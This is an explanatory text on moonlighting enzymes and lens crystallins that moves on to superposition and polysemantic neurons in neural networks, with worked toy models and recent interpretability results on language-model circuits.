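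The two jobs fit together unusually well because both depend on how much iron the cell has. The enzyme needs iron in its active site to work, and the state of that site determines whether the protein binds RNA. A single molecule cannot do both jobs at once, but the cell has thousands of copies, so the balance between the enzyme and the RNA-binding form can shift gradually as the iron level changes.

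### Phosphoglucose isomerase outside the cell

Nearly every cell needs the enzyme phosphoglucose isomerase. It converts glucose-6-phosphate into fructose-6-phosphate, an early step in the breakdown of sugar, and catalyses the reverse reaction when the cell is making glucose.

Outside the cell, the same protein acts as a signal, binding to other cells and changing what they do. According to Jeffery, it causes immature B cells to develop into cells that secrete antibodies, helps embryonic neurons survive, and makes several lines of leukaemia cells mature. It also increases the movement of breast cancer cells during metastasis. The protein has a separate name for several of these roles, including neuroleukin, autocrine motility factor, and differentiation and maturation mediator.

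An enzyme can take on a signalling role without a new active site, because a patch of its outer surface can evolve to fit another molecule. The clearest example in Jeffery's review is another sugar-processing enzyme, the enolase of *Streptococcus* bacteria. A stretch of nine amino acids is enough for it to bind plasminogen, a human blood protein that the bacteria use when they invade tissue. The enolase has the same overall fold as enolases that are not known to bind plasminogen, and it still catalyses its reaction.

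A protein can sometimes lose one job and still do the other. When a cell attaches a phosphate group to phosphoglucose isomerase at serine 185, the protein stops working as an enzyme but can still stimulate cell movement. Jeffery describes a similar result for threonyl-tRNA synthetase, an enzyme that helps cells make proteins and also promotes blood vessel growth. A mutant without the enzyme activity still promotes vessel growth. This suggests that neither protein needs its enzyme activity to do its second job.

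How phosphoglucose isomerase gets out of the cell is less clear. Like similar moonlighting enzymes, it lacks the usual tag that marks a protein for export, and for most of these enzymes the route is unknown. There is good evidence that some bacterial enzymes don't simply leak from dying cells. *Staphylococcus aureus* releases most enolase and aldolase while it is growing fast, when few cells are breaking open. In *E. coli*, changing a single amino acid in enolase stops its release, even in a mutant that still works as an enzyme. These results make export plausible for phosphoglucose isomerase too, but they don't demonstrate it.

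The protein's effects outside the cell need not all be functions in the strict sense. Helping a tumour to spread isn't one, and an effect on cultured leukaemia cells may never have mattered to a healthy animal. Its role in black-footed ferrets is a better candidate. Their embryos need the protein to implant in the womb, and selection would act on an effect that helps pregnancies succeed.

### How many proteins moonlight

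Published counts of moonlighting proteins have grown steadily. The MoonProt database had over 200 in its first version, in 2014, and has more than 500 in its third. The catalogue Database Commons gives 370 for the second. In late 2025, Abrusán and Zelezniak combined MoonProt with another database, MoonDB, to assemble 759 moonlighting proteins, some of which are only computer predictions. MoonDB's hand-checked list has only 63 human and yeast proteins in the release that Database Commons describes.

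Bertolini, Babbi and colleagues (2023), in *MultifacetedProtDB*, compared three databases of moonlighting proteins, which had 47, 103 and 185 human proteins. Only 15 proteins were in all three, and the merged list had 241. These figures imply that 162 of the 241, about two thirds, were in just one database. The small overlap probably means both that many moonlighting proteins are still undiscovered and that the curators disagree about what qualifies.

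The number of proteins that qualify depends heavily on the definition. Bertolini and colleagues built a wider list of 1,103 "multifaceted" human proteins, of which 668 are enzymes with more than one official reaction number. Many of these enzymes would fail Jeffery's test, because their reactions may share an active site or take place in separate parts of a long protein chain.

We can't estimate how common moonlighting is from any of these totals. The 241 proteins are a little over 1% of the roughly 20,000 that human genes encode, but nobody has tested most of the others for a second job. Researchers usually discover moonlighting by accident, often when they are looking for the protein behind some effect and it turns out to be a familiar enzyme. Well-studied proteins are therefore much more likely to be listed. MoonLitDB, a newer resource that uses language models to extract moonlighting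 functions from published papers, can find cases that curators missed, but only if someone has reported the function.

Abrusán and Zelezniak cite estimates of the share of human proteins that moonlight, ranging from 3% to more than 30%. They also show that the records are probably incomplete. On an evolutionary tree of enolases, the known moonlighting proteins are scattered across all the main branches, which suggests that many of their untested relatives moonlight too. A real estimate would require a random sample of proteins and a standard set of tests for other functions. Even that would give only a lower limit, since the tests could miss some functions.

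### The cost of a compromise

Biologists call it adaptive conflict when two jobs need different things from the same protein. A simple model shows when this should matter. Take a property that affects both jobs, such as how rigid the protein is, and call its value *x*. Suppose the protein does one job best at *x* = *a* and the other at *x* = *b*. If the penalty for each job grows with the square of the distance from its best value, the total cost is

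*C*(*x*) = *w*₁(*x* − *a*)² + *w*₂(*x* − *b*)².

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how much a given mismatch harms the animal through each job. The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

2*w*₁(*x* − *a*) + 2*w*₂(*x* − *b*) = 0.

Solving for *x* gives the best compromise, which is the weighted mean of the two best values:

*x*\* = (*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

At this point the distance to *a* is *w*₂/(*w*₁ + *w*₂) times the gap between *a* and *b*, and the distance to *b* is *w*₁/(*w*₁ + *w*₂) times the gap. Putting these distances into the cost gives

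*C*(*x*\*) = (*w*₁*w*₂² + *w*₂*w*₁²)(*a* − *b*)² / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)² = *w*₁*w*₂(*a* − *b*)² / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

No choice of *x* can bring the penalty below this. For example, suppose the enzyme job is done best at a rigidity of 2 and the lens job at 8, on an arbitrary scale, with weights of 3 and 1. The best compromise is (3 × 2 + 1 × 8)/4 = 3.5. The penalty is then 3 × 1.5² = 6.75 for the enzyme job and 1 × 4.5² = 20.25 for the lens job, or 27 in total. The formula also gives 3 × 1 × 36/4 = 27. The lens job accounts for three quarters of the penalty despite its smaller weight, because the compromise lies further from its best value.

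| Situation | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | *a* | *b* | Best compromise | Unavoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme job matters more | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 27 |
| Both matter equally | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 54 |
| Lens job matters far more | 3 | 30 | 2 | 8 | 7.45 | 98.2 |
| Best values closer together | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Same best value | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lens job unaffected by *x* | 3 | 0 | 2 | – | 2 | 0 |

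Cutting the gap to a third, from 6 to 2, cuts the loss from the conflict to a ninth. This loss is always less than the smaller weight multiplied by the square of the gap. In this example, it can't exceed 3 × 36 = 108, however much the lens job matters, because that is the loss from setting *x* entirely for the lens.

There is no trade-off if the new job requires no change in *x*, as in the last two rows. This is more likely because real jobs can often be done with a range of values. An enzyme that is already durable enough for the lens, for example, can become a crystallin without compromise. The jobs may also depend on different properties. The bacterial enolase binds plasminogen with a patch on its surface and catalyses its reaction in a pocket, so either site can evolve without spoiling the other.

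Regulatory DNA can set the amount of a protein separately in each tissue, so the amount causes less conflict between the two jobs than the sequence does. Aconitase also avoids compromise by taking one shape when iron is plentiful and another when iron is scarce. Each shape can suit a different job, but the protein's sequence must still allow both.

Gene duplication removes the conflict if each copy then specialises. In the first example, this would reduce the total penalty by 27 units, so duplication would be a net benefit if maintaining the extra gene added a penalty of less than 27. But the duplication has to happen first, and each copy then has to acquire the right mutations.

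The squared penalty is a reasonable approximation when the mismatch is small, since almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point. It works less well for large mismatches. Once the protein has stopped working as an enzyme, moving *x* further can't make it a worse enzyme, so a protein that does one job well may be better than one that does both badly.

### The duck's active and inactive chains

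Some lineages never split the two jobs of a recruited enzyme between separate genes. Piatigorsky lists the guinea pig's ζ-crystallin gene and the grey kangaroo's μ-crystallin gene as single copies, like the duck's lactate dehydrogenase gene. Either the two jobs conflicted little in these animals, or a useful duplication never occurred.

The gene for the lyase that became δ-crystallin duplicated, and birds such as ducks and chickens have the two copies side by side, about 4,500 DNA letters apart. Piatigorsky argues that the ancestral gene became highly active in the lens before it duplicated. Both copies are equally active in the duck's embryonic lens, and even the chicken's δ2 gene is more active in the lens than in any other tissue researchers had examined. If that order is right, one gene did both jobs for a while, and δ1 lost its enzyme activity later.

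For *Characterization and enzyme activity of argininosuccinate lyase/delta-crystallin of the embryonic duck lens* (1996), researchers separated the four-chain proteins from duck embryos into the five possible combinations, from all δ1 to all δ2. The measured amounts were consistent with the 1:4:6:4:1 ratio expected if equal numbers of the two chains join at random. The all-δ1 protein had no lyase activity, and activity rose in direct proportion to the share of δ2.

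That straight line indicates that δ1, though inactive, still contributes usable parts to its neighbours' active sites. Each site sits between three chains, so if δ1 ruined every site it touched, a mixed protein would have far less activity than its share of δ2. The duck can therefore mix the chains freely without losing δ2's activity.

The heat tests give little support for the idea that δ1 lost its enzyme activity because that activity interfered with its role in the lens. All five mixtures were about equally stable up to 60 °C and lost stability at 65 °C. If catalysis had compromised heat stability, the all-δ1 protein should have been more stable than the all-δ2 one. Losing the activity may have improved some other property, such as solubility at very high concentrations, but a simpler explanation is that once δ2 could supply all the lyase the duck needed, a mutation that disabled δ1 would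 do no harm. In the model, *w*₁ fell to zero for δ1, and its activity could then disappear by chance. An inactive lens protein is therefore weak evidence that its two jobs ever conflicted.

Piatigorsky raises a similar doubt about α-crystallins. One of the two chains, αA, became specialised for the lens after a gene duplication. The other chain, αB, forms clumps in mice without αA, so he suggests that αA may have specialised mainly to keep αB dissolved, rather than to resolve a conflict between two jobs.

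### Octopus and squid crystallins

The S-crystallins of octopus and squid have lost nearly all the activity of their ancestor, the enzyme glutathione S-transferase. A separate transferase in the digestive gland still does the enzyme's original job. The S-crystallin genes have duplicated many times, and the squid *Loligo opalescens* has at least 24 different S-crystallins. The least similar S-crystallin sequences share only 46% of their amino acids.

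*Structure of a Highly Active Cephalopod S-crystallin Mutant* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) compares an octopus S-crystallin with the enzyme from octopus digestive gland. At full speed, each molecule of the gland enzyme carried out about 174 reactions per second with the chemical CDNB, while each crystallin molecule carried out 0.24, about 1/700 as many. The crystallin also binds CDNB poorly, so at low CDNB concentrations the difference is about 6,000-fold.

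To find out why, Tan and colleagues determined the structure of a more active mutant of the crystallin. In the gland enzyme, CDNB and similar compounds fit into an oily pocket. The crystallin has different amino acids at three positions in this pocket (100, 104 and 108), and the pocket has partly collapsed. An aspartate at position 101 probably interferes with an arginine that would otherwise steady the molecules midway through the reaction. The crystallin also has an extra loop, which helps it hold glutathione but seems to obstruct compounds like CDNB.

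They then changed these amino acids back to the ones in the gland enzyme and measured the temperature at which each protein unfolds, with and without glutathione.

| Protein | Reactions per second | Unfolds at | Unfolds at, with glutathione |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gland enzyme | 173.6 | 54.8 °C | 56.5 °C |
| S-crystallin | 0.24 | 48.2 °C | 55.2 °C |
| S-crystallin, positions 100 and 101 restored | 14.1 | 41.5 °C | 41.9 °C |
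| S-crystallin, all four positions restored | 5.6 | 39.2 °C | 39.9 °C |
| Gland enzyme with the crystallin's four amino acids and loop | 1.45 | 42.4 °C | 41.7 °C |

Restoring two positions raised the top speed 59-fold. Restoring all four raised it only 23-fold, but this mutant binds CDNB so much better that its efficiency at low concentrations rose about 500-fold. The fastest mutant, with a different pair of changes at positions 101 and 108, reached about a seventh of the gland enzyme's speed. A few mutations can therefore recover much of an activity the protein lost long ago.

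But the restored proteins were less stable, and glutathione no longer protected them. Tan and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between activity and stability may have been a major force in the evolution of these crystallins. They suggest that a lens protein does better if it keeps glutathione bound, which prevents clumping, than if it attaches the glutathione to another molecule and releases it.

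This is the most direct evidence of adaptive conflict in a crystallin discussed here, but it has problems. The gland enzyme is highly active and also more stable than the crystallin, or about equally stable when both have glutathione, so a protein can be both active and stable. Giving the gland enzyme the crystallin's features cut its activity 120-fold and also made it less stable. Perhaps the rest of each protein has adapted to the amino acids it now has, and swapping a few of them in either direction does damage. A single change to the crystallin, at position 108, increased its activity 44-fold without lowering its unfolding temperature, although the mutant lost the protection from glutathione.

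There may also be too little glutathione for all the S-crystallin chains. If all the protein in a squid lens were S-crystallin, a lens with 860 milligrams of protein per millilitre would contain about 30 millimoles of chains per litre. Tan and colleagues give a range of 2–10 millimoles of glutathione per litre for animal lenses. If that range applies to squid, at most about a third of the chains could hold a glutathione molecule at any time. Glutathione might still help, especially if it moves quickly between chains or is concentrated where the protein is most at risk.

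A few minor S-crystallins in squid lack the extra loop and keep a little of the old activity. Biologists have called one of them a "molecular fossil". Tan and colleagues imitated another squid protein, SL18, by restoring positions 100 and 101 in the octopus crystallin. They infer that some living squid have a quite active S-crystallin, but they did not test SL18 itself, which differs from the octopus protein in other ways.

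### The scallop's inactive crystallin

Scallops recruited a different enzyme, aldehyde dehydrogenase, and its descendant Ω-crystallin is the only crystallin in their lenses. Piatigorsky (2008) reports in *Evolution of Mollusc Lens Crystallins* that the scallop protein has no enzyme activity and does not bind NAD or NADH, the small molecules the enzyme needs for its reaction. It therefore can't filter ultraviolet light by holding NADH. The protein has four chains but moves through a sizing column as though it had two, which Piatigorsky takes as a sign that its structure has adapted to the lens.

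The η-crystallin of elephant shrews belongs to the same enzyme family but is still active. A different gene supplies most of the related enzyme in the liver, so η-crystallin might seem to have been as free to lose its activity as the duck's δ1 chain.

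## How a network stores several features in shared neurons

When a protein's two functions require different amino acids, its sequence has to be a compromise between them. Features that share neurons interfere with each other mostly when they are active at the same time, so features that rarely occur together can often share neurons without much interference. The best-known reason for sharing is a shortage of neurons, but training can also produce shared neurons when there are plenty.

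### Polysemanticity and superposition

Polysemanticity is a property of a single neuron's responses, while superposition is the claim that a layer or space represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemanticity, but each can occur without the other.

Once the French and dog directions were at right angles, they were an example of polysemanticity without superposition, because both neurons responded to both features but there were only two features in two dimensions.

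Superposition can also occur in parts of a network that have no neurons, polysemantic or otherwise. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and no non-linear function acts on the entries one at a time. Rotating the whole space, and adjusting the weights that write to it and read from it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually reserves the word "neuron" for places where individual entries do have special status, such as the inputs to a ReLU.

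If a layer has five neurons and ten features, and each feature needs at least one neuron, some neuron must carry more than one feature. Other neurons may still carry only one. If the features that share a neuron are closely related, like the names of the months, the neuron isn't polysemantic in the usual sense.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as overlapping feature directions from which some decoder can recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. Without the decoder condition, a thousand arrows drawn on a sheet of paper would count as two dimensions representing a thousand features. The definition also covers small sets of overlapping features, while the usual sense of the word requires more features than dimensions.

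### A network that has to compress its input

Much of the theory comes from a very small network that Elhage and colleagues trained on artificial data. Its input **x** is a list of *n* features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

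**h** = W**x**

**x**′ = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

W is a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns. Column *i*, or **w**ᵢ, is the direction of feature *i*. The same table turned on its side, Wᵀ, reads the features back, and **b** is a list of constants, or biases. For a single feature, the output is

*x*ᵢ′ = ReLU(|**w**ᵢ|² *x*ᵢ + Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) *x*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features *j*. The first term is the signal. If the column has length 1, this term equals the feature's true value. The sum is the interference. Feature *j* contributes its own value multiplied by the dot product of the two columns, which is 0 for directions at right angles. For columns of length 1, it is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.

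The ReLU makes some of this interference harmless. When feature *i* is absent and the interference is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, which is correct. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it lowers the output when the feature is present.

Training minimises the average of

Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²,

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts. Representing another feature reduces its own error but can add interference to the rest. In a version of the network without the ReLU, the interference always costs at least as much as the extra feature is worth once the dimensions are full, so superposition never pays.

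### Two features in one dimension

The smallest useful case has two features and one hidden number, *h*. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The two features are equally important, and the network has no bias term.

If the network stores only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), it reproduces that feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the other. It is wrong by 1 whenever the second feature is present, so the expected squared error is *p*.

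It could instead store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Probability | *h* | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Sharing fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network outputs neither. The expected error is 2*p*². At *p* = 0.05, this is 0.005, compared with 0.05 for storing one feature. The relative advantage of sharing shrinks as the features become more common and disappears at *p* = 0.5, where both options have an expected error of 0.5.

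Importance changes the threshold. Suppose errors on the second feature count only *v* times as much as errors on the first, with *v* below 1. Dropping the second feature now costs *vp*, and sharing costs (1 + *v*)*p*², so sharing pays if

*p* < *v* / (1 + *v*).

The threshold is about 0.09 for *v* = 0.1 and about 0.01 for *v* = 0.01. So at *p* = 0.05, a feature with a tenth of the importance is still worth including, but one with a hundredth is not.

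Shi and colleagues use the equal-importance example in their survey and point out that it depends on the ReLU. The best linear reading of *h* leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features are. Each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the total unexplained variance is also *p*(1 − *p*). The network could do equally well by storing one feature and always guessing the average value of the other, so without the ReLU it gains nothing from sharing.

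The result also depends on how often the features occur together. If that probability is *q*, the error from sharing is 2*q*, so features that never occur together can share without error. For features that always occur together, *q* = *p*, and opposite directions give an error of 2*p*, twice the error from dropping one of them. But the network can then put both features in the same direction and reproduce both exactly from one number.

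### Sparsity and importance in trained networks

Gradient descent finds solutions much like these. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, in directions at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stored the top four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, which produces some positive interference that the ReLU cannot remove unless a negative bias offsets it.

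In another experiment, they trained networks to store two features in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the chance of each feature being present from 1 down to 0.01. Depending on these settings, the network left out the second feature, stored both features in the dimension, or stored only the second. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. The binary example suggests that this is because each option's loss follows its own curve, and the option with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two curves cross.

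Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a related model and measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. The measure, called capacity, is

*C*ᵢ = |**w**ᵢ|⁴ / Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ)²,

where this sum includes feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has ½, and each feature in the pentagon has 2/5, so the five together use exactly two dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

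In their model, the most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between may share. Sharing appears only if the features' values are uneven enough. The average fourth power of a feature's deviation from its mean must be more than three times its squared variance, where three is the ratio for a bell curve. A binary feature that is present 5% of the time has a ratio of about 18. The ratio drops below 3 when the feature is present more than about 21% of the time, whereas the earlier example favoured sharing up to 50%. The threshold therefore depends on the model, but both models favour sharing for rare features.

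These hidden layers had no neurons in the strict sense, because no ReLU acted on **h**. When Elhage and colleagues added one, features began to line up with individual neurons. They used ten features and five neurons, and for each level of sparsity they examined the best of 1,000 trained networks. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, the three most important ones still had their own neurons, while the next three shared two. When features were present 5–8% of the time, the network represented eight of them with five neurons, all polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature activated a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

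Interference that is low on ordinary inputs can be high on inputs that an attacker has altered. A small change can slightly activate many overlapping features at once, so that their effects on one output add up. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Adversarial examples may have other causes too, and Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to them in practice.

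### Sharing when there is room to spare

Rotation, as in the French and dog example, is the simplest way to get polysemantic neurons when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers who know the directions can undo it by rotating the space back. This doesn't work for superposition, because the directions still overlap however the space is rotated.

Training can also produce overlapping groups of neurons when the task doesn't require them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 neurons on 16 on-off inputs. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the network had to detect whether both members of any pair were on. It could have used one or two separate neurons for each pair, but one neuron responded to four of the eight pairs.

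The network still worked because it spread each pair over several neurons. Inputs 3 and 11, which formed a pair, both had positive weights to the same six neurons that pushed the output towards "yes". Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different pairs and had only two such neurons in common, so turning both on produced a much weaker signal, and another neuron pushed the output towards "no".

Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping solutions because so many exist. A rough count makes this plausible. Without overlap, each of the 16 neurons can serve one of the eight pairs or none, which allows at most 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, arrangements. If each pair can use any five neurons, there are 4,368⁸, or about 10²⁹, arrangements, and all of them overlap because eight separate groups of five would need 40 neurons. The count does not prove the explanation, since many of these arrangements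 would overlap too much to work and gradient descent does not pick among them at random. Adler and colleagues also call for more evidence.

The random weights at the start of training can have a similar effect. According to *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, chance can assign two unrelated features to the same neuron at the start, and training can then strengthen the overlap, even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The cause may be noise in the neurons or regularisation, an added penalty that can favour using few neurons per feature. If 256 features each start out strongest on a random one of 4,096 neurons, each of the 32,640 pairs of features has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting on the same neuron. About eight pairs would therefore do so, although there are 16 neurons for every feature. Such an overlap should be more likely to survive training if the two features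 seldom occur together, because it then adds little to the network's error.

When features are correlated, overlap between them can help a network. Prieto and colleagues studied this with a version of the toy network whose features were real words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which appeared in each chunk. They then trained the network to compress and reconstruct each chunk's list of words.

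Words that often appear together ended up with overlapping directions, and this interference helped the network reconstruct them. For instance, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". Each month's direction partly overlapped with those of the months it tends to appear with, so the twelve directions formed a circle. If a text mentioned all the months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so the network did not wrongly indicate that the word was present.

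The word "Beatles" is a clearer example. The network barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. In real text, the network explained more than half of its variance, and interference from the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When those words appeared without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal they produced.

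This arrangement was most common when the hidden layer was very small or when training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights. The squared lengths of 10,000 separate directions of length 1 add up to 10,000, while the total can be as low as 200 for a solution that relies on correlations and has 200 dimensions, so weight decay favours that solution. Elhage and colleagues had earlier found that their networks tended to put correlated features at right angles, and placed them side by side only if there was no room. Their artificial correlations were much simpler than those in real text, where a small number of broad patterns account for much of the variation.

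Some neurons appear polysemantic only because an observer has divided up the features differently from the network. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that tests can misclassify a response to one word as a response to several concepts. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may just be detecting the word.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. One neuron could respond to hundreds of cities, but the network mainly used two features, the cities' coordinates. Keeping only these features lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing them lowered it to 22%.

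These causes can operate together, and according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. Finding many polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't show that a network has too few dimensions to give each feature its own. Showing that requires evidence that the network represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

### How many features a layer can hold

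A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. For a fixed limit on the overlap between any two directions, that number grows exponentially with the dimension. But a network usually has to handle several features at once, and the interference between them adds up.

Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, show the difficulty. Any two have a dot product of −½, so the ReLU recovers a single active feature exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty input.

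The number of dimensions a layer needs therefore depends on how many features are active together, *k*, and on how the next stage reads them. According to the results that Shi and colleagues review, reading any combination of up to *k* active features out of *d* with one fixed linear map requires a number of dimensions roughly proportional to *k*² log *d*. About *k* log(*d*/*k*) dimensions are enough if a decoder instead searches for a sparse combination of features that explains the activations.

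For a million possible features, ten of them active, the first expression gives about 1,400 and the second about 115. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so these figures are not estimates for a real network. The growth rates are more informative. Doubling *k* quadruples the first figure and slightly less than doubles the second, while doubling the number of possible features hardly changes either.

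Making the activations larger does not help a linear decoder because it increases the signal and the interference by the same factor, as *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) explains.

A neuron in the next layer can do more than a linear map because it can apply a threshold, but it cannot run a search. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) gives constants for a single layer of thresholds reading features with randomly chosen directions. For *k*⁴ possible features, the layer needs about 18*k* log *k* dimensions, which is about 410 dimensions for 10,000 features when *k* = 10. This grows much more slowly than *k*², but the guarantee is weaker because it concerns random inputs, while the *k*² figure covers every possible combination.

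These formulas are hard to apply to a language model because they assume that the features and their directions are known or deliberately chosen. Researchers do not know the complete set of features in a trained model or how many are typically active. The theory shows that a layer could hold far more features than it has neurons, but researchers need measurements to establish whether it does.

### Computing with shared neurons

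For storage, it is enough that a later stage can recover the features. A network also has to combine features into new ones, for example to detect that a text is in French *and* mentions a dog. Computing these combinations for many pairs of features takes more resources than storing the results.

Shi and colleagues describe a counting argument by Adler and Shavit. Suppose a network design must be able to compute a given million "and" combinations and output the answers in any order, depending on its weights. Specifying one of the possible orders takes about 18 million bits, which the weights have to hold. If each weight holds 8 bits, a single layer with *m* inputs and *m* neurons needs *m* to be at least about 1,500. By contrast, the number of dimensions needed to store a few active answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

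In general, the number of combinations such a design can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially. This limit on computation applies to designs that must handle every version of a task. A network built for one fixed task can be much smaller.

Trained networks can compute with neurons shared between features, at least in small cases. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the features were sparse, the network used fewer neurons because some of them handled several features. Some neurons also inhibited the unwanted outputs that others caused.

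A later example of a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that this advantage came from an accidental mixture of the inputs in the task, and that it disappeared without the mixture.

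In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a network to share neurons among features on the corrected task by changing the loss. The network again learned only half of the 100 features when trained with the usual squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, so one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as 16 errors of ½, compared with four under squared error. The network therefore gets a lower loss by computing every feature slightly wrong than by ignoring half of them.

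In the resulting network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test whether the choice of neurons identified the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that one feature produced and moved them onto another feature's neurons. For every pair of features that used the same number of neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature. The network's outputs were also slightly too low, which reduced interference with inactive features.

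This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a shared computation. It doesn't show that language models compute in the same way, because they use a different loss and have many layers. Reading a combined feature from a language model's activations would not be enough to show this either. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random layers make every pairwise "and" readable from their activations without training, so researchers would still need an intervention such as ablation.

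## How often neurons in language models do unrelated jobs

Small networks show that training can give one neuron several unrelated jobs, but not how often this happens in a language model. Until 2025, most researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, thought most neurons had several unrelated jobs. Several studies in 2026 suggest that such neurons are much rarer, but the studies count different things and researchers still disagree about what the counts mean.

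### The older view

In a standard example from 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work on similar neurons in the image classifier ResNet50. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

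Attempts to score neurons for interpretability gave discouraging results. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls two from 2023 in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In Bricken's study, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The other project, which Cammarata had started at OpenAI, explained neurons automatically and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

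These scores measure how well people could explain neurons with the tools of the time, not how many jobs the neurons had. A neuron with one job that nobody recognised would also have scored 0. Still, results like these led much of the field to study the features found by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also found that neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account of AlexNet, an early image classifier, than the directions along which its activations vary most.

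### Circuits traced through neurons

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues compared neurons directly with autoencoder features in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, the small sets of parts that account for most of a model's performance on a task. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, for example "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like".

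They used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, contributed to its preference for the right verb. They then kept only the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (*m*₍circuit₎ − *m*₍none₎) / (*m*₍model₎ − *m*₍none₎)

Here *m* is the strength of the model's preference for the right verb, measured with only the circuit working, with no neurons working, and with the whole model working. If these three values were 4.6, 1 and 5, the faithfulness would be (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also ablated only the circuit, which should remove the preference.

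A circuit of about 200 neurons, roughly 0.04% of the model's 459,000 (32 layers of 14,336), gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no sparser. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they used the output of each layer, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons' activations. Circuits found in those outputs were about 100 times as large.

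Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

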